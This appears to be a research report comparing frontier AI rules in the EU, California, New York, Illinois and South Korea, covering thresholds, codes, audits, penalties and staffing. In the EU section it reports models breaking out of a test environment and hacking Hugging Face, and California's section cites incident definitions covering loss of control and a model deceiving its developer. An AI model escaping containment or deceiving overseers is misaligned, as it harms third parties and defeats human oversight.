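According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters on a large data set. The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act classifies a model this way if its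 training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold. The Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 still had the original 10^25 figure.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's text of *Article 52*. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that notice is required this early because training takes considerable planning and companies set aside the computing power in advance.

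The hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, which needs 3.6 × 10^25 operations and about six weeks of training on 20,000 chips, would cross the threshold of 10^25 operations on about the twelfth day. But the developer would know this in advance from its own plan, so the two-week notification period would begin before training did. The Commission should therefore hear about a model well before its release.

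With the notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, for instance because it is much less capable than the leading models. If the Commission accepts the argument, the heavier duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects the argument, those duties count as having applied since the model crossed the threshold, so a developer that didn't meet them while it waited could have been in breach for months. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, but unlike under a licensing system, a slow answer doesn't keep the model off the market.

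If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, the Commission can designate the model itself. The Commission says in a separate set of answers that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive for a designation. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

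### What providers have to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties, set out in the European Commission's text of *Article 53*. It must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, and hand it to the AI Office on request;
- give the businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
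- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Article 54 also requires a company outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The public cannot see most of this compliance work. Anyone can check whether a company has published a training summary, but only the AI Office can demand the technical file.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. A business that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the hypothetical model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. Even then, the business has to document only its own changes.

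*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The article doesn't define a passing score, so the developer decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for release, and the Commission can challenge that decision afterwards.

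The Act is less clear about models that a company uses only internally. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research may therefore have few duties, although if it later releases the model, it must also assess the risks from the model's development. China's rules exempt internal models more clearly.

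### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not define a state-of-the-art evaluation or specify how much providers must reduce a risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, provides much of this detail. The AI Office organised the drafting, and companies, academics and civil-society groups contributed.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories may rely on it to show that they comply with the Act until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical document written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request. Companies that follow such a standard will be legally presumed to comply, but the Act gives no such presumption to companies that follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

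The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, the developer must write a safety framework and always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider what the model can do when acting as an agent. The developer sets criteria for how much risk it will accept, tests the model, normally brings in independent evaluators, and sends the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release. After a serious incident, it must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

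In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that providers still partly define safety by their own criteria. A developer decides what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and does not have to disclose that these are its own decisions. Lena proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This discretion looks like the Code's most serious weakness, since two signatories could follow the Code faithfully and accept quite different levels of risk. A uniform pass mark would solve that problem only if regulators had reliable tests to base it on.

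OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

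The Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help them comply. It made no such promise to other companies. The promise mattered less because nobody could be fined that year, but it gave signatories a reason to show the AI Office unfinished work.

### A year of duties without penalties

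Between August 2025 and August 2026, the AI Office supervised developers mainly through what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission describes these in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* as talks meant to improve how companies assess and reduce systemic risks, and says it received information from providers during the year. The document gives no figures for notifications, safety frameworks or incident reports, and no example of a change a company made because of the talks.

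People involved describe the talks as friendly. Matthieu Delescluse, who heads the AI Office's safety unit, said the office was in dialogue with most providers, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian summary of a Politico article. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, calls the supervision "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Both have an interest in good relations, so their accounts are weak evidence of how closely the office examined any provider's models.

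Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 more than 30 companies had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in the dialogues. Not all were necessarily in breach, because some may have sold only older models, which had a 2027 deadline. But publishing the summary is one of the simplest duties to meet and the easiest for an outsider to check. If this many companies had not done it after a year, cooperation alone was probably not reaching the developers that had the least contact with the Commission.

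The AI Office also had trouble with companies it did talk to. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities. Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access, according to Agence Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that from August 2026 developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access. Until then, a developer could decline without risking a fine.

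In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Parliament does not receive the confidential incident reports, so his complaint doesn't show whether OpenAI had told the AI Office. If the AI Office also first learned of the incident from the blog, the reporting duty failed its most important test so far.

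The European Commission's notice of 3 August 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, reports that the 60-member scientific panel had recently held its first meeting. The panel's alerts can therefore have played little or no part in the rules' first twelve months. The notice also announces the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, to support the office's work on testing and evaluating models.

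### How many people supervise the developers

The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The office is the only authority that supervises general-purpose model providers across the EU, but it also promotes the use of AI, funds research and represents the Commission abroad. Its total staff is therefore much larger than the number who supervise frontier developers.

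According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought the total to about 160, but Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that a Commission official put it at around 145 by the summer of 2026. The office had apparently hired fewer people than it planned or lost some staff.

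The 36 people in The Next Web's headline are the staff of one unit, which evaluates the most advanced models. Politico counted 37 officials in the same unit, known as A3, one of six in the office. Dagens PS gives an outside researcher's estimate of about 35 and adds that the job will probably take more than 150. Agence Europe's figure of 40 out of 140 counts everyone who works on AI safety, which may include a few people outside the unit. These figures roughly agree. About a quarter of the office works on the risks of frontier models, and that quarter mostly excludes the people who handle copyright or training summaries.

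AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the other sources. It reports that the Commission was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people" to monitor AI companies. The existing unit already had almost exactly that many staff, so AP may have mistaken a team that was starting to use its powers for a new one. The Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026) reports that the Commission was recruiting contract staff for two units but did not expect them to increase staff numbers until 2027.

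Thirty-seven people may be enough for today's caseload. About 30 models were above the threshold in April 2025, so the unit has slightly more than one person per model. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts growth that would leave each person with four or five models by the end of 2028 if the unit stayed at its current size. These ratios overstate the work, because one company's models share a safety framework and not all of them reach the EU market. But American drug and nuclear regulators had long experience of their industries before their queues became a problem, while the AI Office has had to recruit staff as it learns what to ask.

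The Commission has been slow to find staff for the AI Office's safety unit. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, ran it herself. Delescluse, appointed head in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in telecoms policy, but no direct experience of AI safety. The unit did recruit specialists from industry, including a former Google employee, but at least one expert who had tested models for OpenAI has already left. Developers can pay specialists far more than the Commission does. On 18 May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

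### The powers that began in August 2026

The AI Office can now enforce the rules in steps, which Martino Lena links to articles of the Act. It can demand documents and other information under Article 91. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and require corrective measures under Article 93. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that the office can commission independent evaluations and get access to source code. In serious cases the Commission can tell a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

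The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

Below that, the fixed amount applies, so a well-funded start-up with almost no sales could face a fine of €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, five times X's fine under the Digital Services Act. A provider also risks a fine if it gives inaccurate answers or refuses access to a model, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. The office can therefore penalise obstruction without first proving that a model is dangerous. This may be the more useful power while tests for dangerous capabilities remain unreliable.

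The Commission still can't make developers wait for approval. But developers notify it early enough that it can ask about a model before release, and a developer that expects a recall order may prefer to delay the release. The threat of a recall is weaker for open-weight models. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 as an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. An order could stop Moonshot from offering such a model in the EU, but users would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

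The Commission still calls the dialogues its "first tool of choice" and plans to use formal powers only where dialogue fails. Yet it sent its first formal requests for information before the end of August.

### What the Omnibus delayed

Six days before the powers began, the EU brought into force the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed other parts of the Act. The Commission had proposed it in late 2025 after businesses complained that it was difficult to prepare, and negotiators agreed on it on 7 May 2026. The table compares the dates and the guidance that companies had.

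| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus | Guidance available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Code of Practice, July 2025 |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Same Code |
| Labelling of chatbots, deepfakes and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Mostly unchanged; 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marks from existing systems | Separate code and guidelines, 2026 |
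| High-risk uses, such as employment and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Standards unfinished |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Standards unfinished |

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Companies would have had to meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight without an agreed way to show that they had done so. Developers of general-purpose models did not have this problem, because the Act let them use the Code until a standard was ready. The Code was also published late, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, but still three weeks before the duties applied.

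Enforcement was also simpler to organise for models because one office in Brussels supervises them, whereas the high-risk rules depend on authorities in 27 countries and on outside bodies that certify products. In its August notice, the European Commission was still reminding governments to designate those authorities properly and give them enough resources.

Politics may matter as much as preparation. Jordamøn (2026) reports in the newsletter *LLMs on Lockdown* that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally lobbied to exempt regulated industrial products from the Act and won support from France and Italy. The high-risk rules apply to many European manufacturers and employers, while the duties for frontier models apply mostly to American and Chinese companies, which probably had fewer allies among the negotiating governments.

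The labelling rules help to distinguish between these explanations. They apply to many European businesses, and national authorities enforce a large part of them, yet they kept their original date apart from one short extension. Like the model rules, they had a finished code, which more than 180 organisations had signed by early August. This suggests that the model rules kept their date mainly because usable guidance was ready in time. The comparison is imperfect, since labelling a chatbot costs much less than redesigning a medical device, and companies had less reason to oppose it.

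Worry about the newest models may also have contributed to the agreement, which came a month after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The Hugging Face break-in happened too late to have influenced it.

The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office took on this added work the same summer it began enforcing the rules for frontier models.

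## State laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2025 and 2026

California enacted its law more than a year after the EU's, but it could seek penalties against frontier developers from 1 January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could. New York and Illinois followed with laws that copy most of California's definitions and add registration, faster incident reports and, in Illinois, a yearly outside audit. All three states let a developer release a model without an official's approval.

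### California's SB 53

The California Senate passed the final version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as its effective date. The bill left out the most disputed parts of SB 1047, including the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the annual audit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

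The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which AGORA's copy of the statute defines as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that people could find elsewhere in similar form doesn't count.

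Large frontier developers, which are above both the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue line, must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects unreleased weights and manages models that it uses only internally. Each company, rather than the state, decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it must then comply with its framework and can face a penalty if it does not. The penalty makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it may also lead companies to promise less. A company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

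When these companies release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models. California goes further on internal models than China, whose filing rules exempt them, or the EU, whose duties for them are unclear.

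The duty to report incidents covers less than its name suggests. A "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

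Under this wording, a thief could copy a company's best model without triggering a report if nobody was hurt. A model that broke into another company's computers would usually be reportable only under the last item. The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

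California's law also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to, for example, a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An engineer who trains models but has no such responsibility doesn't get this protection and has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

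Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, far below the EU's. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no civil penalty under the act for ignoring their lighter duties.

The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the act gives it no power to inspect a developer or order changes. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027, so for the law's first year outsiders depend on what companies and officials choose to reveal.

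### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a much harsher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that version forbade releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It applied to companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power, whatever their revenue.

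Governors of New York can negotiate changes to a bill when they sign it, and the legislature then passes those changes as a separate amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul announced that she had signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to the references in AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the entire original text. It removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, and replaced New York's definitions with California's.

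The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also postponed the start date from the ninetieth day after the original act became law to 1 January 2027. The ninetieth day after 19 December was 19 March, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment, so the harsher original version may have been in force for about a week.

New York's amended act is still stricter than California's in several ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so they can't gain time by delaying their own investigation. New York also requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them.

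A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. It can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so developers' duties could grow without another vote in the legislature. Large frontier developers will split the office's costs. Their payments come with no review deadlines, unlike drug companies' FDA fees, because the office has no applications to decide.

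From January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company, its offices, three contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The company must renew it every two years. This is registration rather than licensing, because the act gives the office no grounds for refusing a statement. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which the office can impose itself after a hearing.

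The New York office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list will show which companies consider themselves covered, which will help settle how many developers the state laws cover. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a database that in May 2026 contained only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS infers that the laws would cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too few, since outsiders can't easily estimate the later training that the laws also count.

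RAISE has no whistleblower protection. The first version of the bill did, and CSIS calls its removal a missed opportunity.

### The outside audit

According to CSIS, SB 1047's requirement for a yearly outside audit reappeared in SB 53 and RAISE, but neither law kept it. Legislators added the audit to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. RAISE included an audit when it was introduced, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the signed act. Instead of an audit, both laws now require large developers only to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

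In February 2025, Illinois Representative Daniel Didech introduced a bill that required a yearly check by an outside auditor, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025). Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which kept the requirement. MeriTalk reports that SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to regulate large frontier developers and the first to require an outside audit.

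The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out the procedure:

1. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can insist that the auditor read this on its premises and take no copies.
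3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, describes any serious departures from them, and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

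The audit checks compliance, including whether the developer has followed its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass by following it. CSIS discusses this requirement together with outside evaluations, in which experts test the model, but an Illinois auditor does not have to test anything. The developer also chooses the auditor, pays the fee and redacts the report, including the copy it must send to the state. The rules still improve on self-reporting, because someone outside the company will see the unredacted evidence and a named lead auditor must sign the result.

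Deciding what to audit against is the harder problem. The Illinois act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but hardly exist for frontier AI. New York City had to delay its audits of hiring tools when companies asked what the rules meant. The Illinois act leaves almost 18 months between signature and the first audits to work out the standards, but doesn't name who should do it.

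The audit clause probably survived in Illinois partly because leading developers accepted it. According to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the bill, and an Anthropic representative said leading companies already took several of its measures voluntarily. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 two years earlier is weak evidence of how it viewed the audit, because that bill also exposed developers to lawsuits.

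### California's rules for auditors

California returned to the issue of outside checks on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills that address auditors but do not require developers to use them.

The first, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish how auditors can apply for recognition, the criteria they must meet, and the grounds for suspending them. The agency must consider auditors' technical expertise, methods and independence. A recognised organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment terms cannot depend on its findings.

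The act expressly does not require anyone to hire such an organisation. The main incentive to do so comes from lawsuits over harm caused by an AI system, in which an audit that met the standards identified under the act is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. A company might well pay for an audit for that reason, although one that found serious faults could help the plaintiff.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill that would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The final law gives the work to an existing agency and requires it to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know how the models work, but they will also help write the criteria for the people who may audit their employers.

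The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. An early version also set minimum standards for any AI audit carried out under a state law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the Government Operations Agency expected this to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025. It was enacted a year later, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CIO Dive reports that the register has standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

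Illinois lacks a way to tell competent auditors from incompetent ones, and the laws together could provide it. But California's deadline for publishing the criteria is the day the Illinois audit duty begins. Unless the California agency finishes early, developers will have to choose their first Illinois auditors without the criteria.

### From signature to duty

The states gave companies very different amounts of time to prepare.

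| Law | Signed | Duty begins | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, all main duties | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 94 |
| SB 315, registration | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 179 |
| RAISE, all main duties | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 378 |
| SB 813, criteria for auditors (a duty on the state) | 9 September 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 479 |
| SB 315, framework and audit | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 544 |

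California's interval was short mainly because most of the state's laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them. It was workable because the largest developers already had safety frameworks. New York's interval was about as long as the EU's between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of its duties for general-purpose models. The Illinois audit requirement has the longest delay, which is also the easiest to justify because the audit depends on a profession that barely exists.

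Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the Illinois act takes effect. The sections on incident reports and whistleblowers set no later date, so they probably apply from that day. Illinois allows 72 hours to report an incident, as New York does.

None of the three acts delays enforcement. A state's attorney general can sue as soon as a duty applies, whereas the EU imposes no fines in the first year. State authorities also have less to prepare before they can begin, because they lack the EU's powers to evaluate models and order recalls.

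### Strict bills and company practice

CSIS concludes, with good evidence, that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing company practice became law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed the milder SB 53, and New York cut RAISE down to something close to SB 53. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

The pattern is weaker in the laws that came after SB 53. Both later states went further than California in some respect, and Illinois went furthest. Leading developers already published safety frameworks, but they did not register their owners with a financial regulator or share the cost of running it. A yearly compliance audit with a published report goes well beyond disclosing whether outsiders helped with testing. The CSIS comparison makes the Illinois law look milder than it is, because it lists a typical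 deadline of 15 days for incident reports, while the enacted law sets 72 hours.

The provisions that failed in SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE would also have let a court decide that a developer should not have released a model. The laws that passed all leave that decision to the company and require it to publish, report, register or submit to an audit. So legislators may be able to add more demanding checks than CSIS's conclusion suggests, as long as they don't try to control the release itself. This is a guess based on one veto and three enacted laws, and companies' growing acceptance of audits would explain much of the same evidence.

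### Federal attempts to block state laws

In 2025 Congress considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. If the moratorium had passed in that form, it would probably have blocked all three laws until 2035. The administration then turned to measures that didn't need a new statute. According to CSIS, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission review whether those rules interfered with its work.

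In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created an AI litigation task force to challenge state laws in court. It also outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would displace existing and future state laws.

Trump's order did not stop states from legislating. Hochul signed RAISE in the same month, and Illinois enacted a stricter law seven months later with almost no opposing votes. The order may have encouraged New York to soften RAISE in March, but California's example is the more likely reason, because the amendment closely copied SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum was already asking in autumn 2025, before Trump signed the order, whether New York would align its bill with SB 53.

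An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court to block it. That is difficult while Congress has passed no frontier AI statute for the state laws to conflict with. The task force would have to rely largely on the Constitution, for instance by arguing that a state was burdening interstate commerce or forcing companies to speak. Disclosure duties are less exposed to a free-speech challenge than a licence would be, because they don't stop anyone from releasing a model. New York and Illinois make registration a condition of operating, but a company can meet it by filing a form and paying its share of the costs.

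All three laws allow for a federal system. California and New York may let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard, though New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also required independent audits.

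## South Korea's law and countries without one, 2024 to 2026

South Korea's National Assembly passed a law covering frontier developers on 26 December 2024, nine months before California did. The law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026, but the responsible ministry promised not to fine anyone in the first year except in extreme cases. The United Kingdom and Japan have government institutes for AI safety, but by early December 2026 neither had imposed a binding duty on frontier developers.

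### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The Act both promotes and regulates AI. The science ministry's announcement of its passage lists support for research, training data and data centres alongside the rules for companies. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, those rules cover only three areas: "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring, transparency about generative AI, and the safety of high-performance AI. Only the safety rules are aimed at frontier developers.

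The ministry's decree sets the threshold for high-performance AI at 10^26 operations of cumulative training, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). This is the same as California's threshold and ten times the EU's. A developer whose system exceeds it may have to draw up a risk-management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report to the ministry. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply.

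The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), about a fiftieth of California's, according to *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company risks a fine if it breaks the rules on notifying people that it uses AI, fails to appoint a local representative, or defies an order from the minister to stop or correct something. Failing to assess a model's risks does not by itself lead to a fine. The ministry would first have to discover the failure and issue an order, and the developer would have to ignore it. Even then, the fine would be trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

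Companies learned the details late. The Ministry of Science and ICT took comments on its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* from 12 November to 22 December 2025. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that two days after the comment period closed, the ministry said it would keep the decree largely as drafted. Companies therefore had 29 days' notice of the near-final rules, although the Act had passed 392 days before it applied. The government also promulgated an amended version on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026).

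### A first year without fines

Yoo reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines. The grace period lasts at least a year and also covers investigations. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, it excludes cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. The Korean ministry already has enforcement powers, unlike the European Commission in the EU's first year, and has only said it will mostly not use them. It could therefore act immediately after a fatal accident.

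IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* is harsher, calling the grace period "multi-year" and quoting ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry has committed only to a minimum of one year, but Asia News Network reports that officials may extend it. The moratorium description is close to accurate for frontier developers, because the ministry checks compliance and punishes breaches only after something has gone badly wrong.

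The ministry has spent the year on guidance, issuing guidelines on five subjects, including advanced AI safety, and opening a help desk through a software industry association. Companies that are unsure whether their product is high-impact can ask the ministry to decide, but only a little over ten requests had come in by September, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026). The ministry was revising its high-impact guidelines, with an internal target of January 2027 and a final deadline of mid-2027. The revision suggests that the criteria are unclear, despite the small number of requests. Companies have little reason to ask for a decision while nobody is investigating.

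The ministry does not appear to have said publicly that any model has met the 10^26 threshold. Some probably have, since CSIS counted three models above that level, including one from OpenAI, which sells in South Korea. Korean developers are less likely to be covered. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, describes the country as still catching up, so the safety duties probably fall only on foreign companies for now.

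*AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that an executive at the cloud company Amazon Web Services praised the Korean approach at a conference. He argued that duties work best when standards and guidance already exist, and that a year of guidance gives companies and officials time to prepare them. His company has an interest in gentle enforcement, but New York City's delayed audits of hiring tools support his argument. The argument applies better to the rules on high-impact AI, where the ministry is still working out the boundaries, than to a duty that depends on a single number.

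Some Korean legislators want stronger rules. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills to amend the Act proposed between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the current law lacks an adequate system for them. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Others would loosen the Act, for instance by exempting minor photo editing from the labelling rules.

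The government wants to keep developing AI quickly. In September, when American AI executives were calling for a slower pace, Bae wrote that South Korea "cannot afford" to slow down, although he wanted safety work to keep up, according to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026). On 6 November, Ha Jung-woo, vice-chairman of the presidential AI strategy council, said the Basic Act would guide other ministries when they write or amend their own laws. Electronic Times' *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (2026) reports that he aimed to make the rules more predictable for companies.

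### Britain's promised bill

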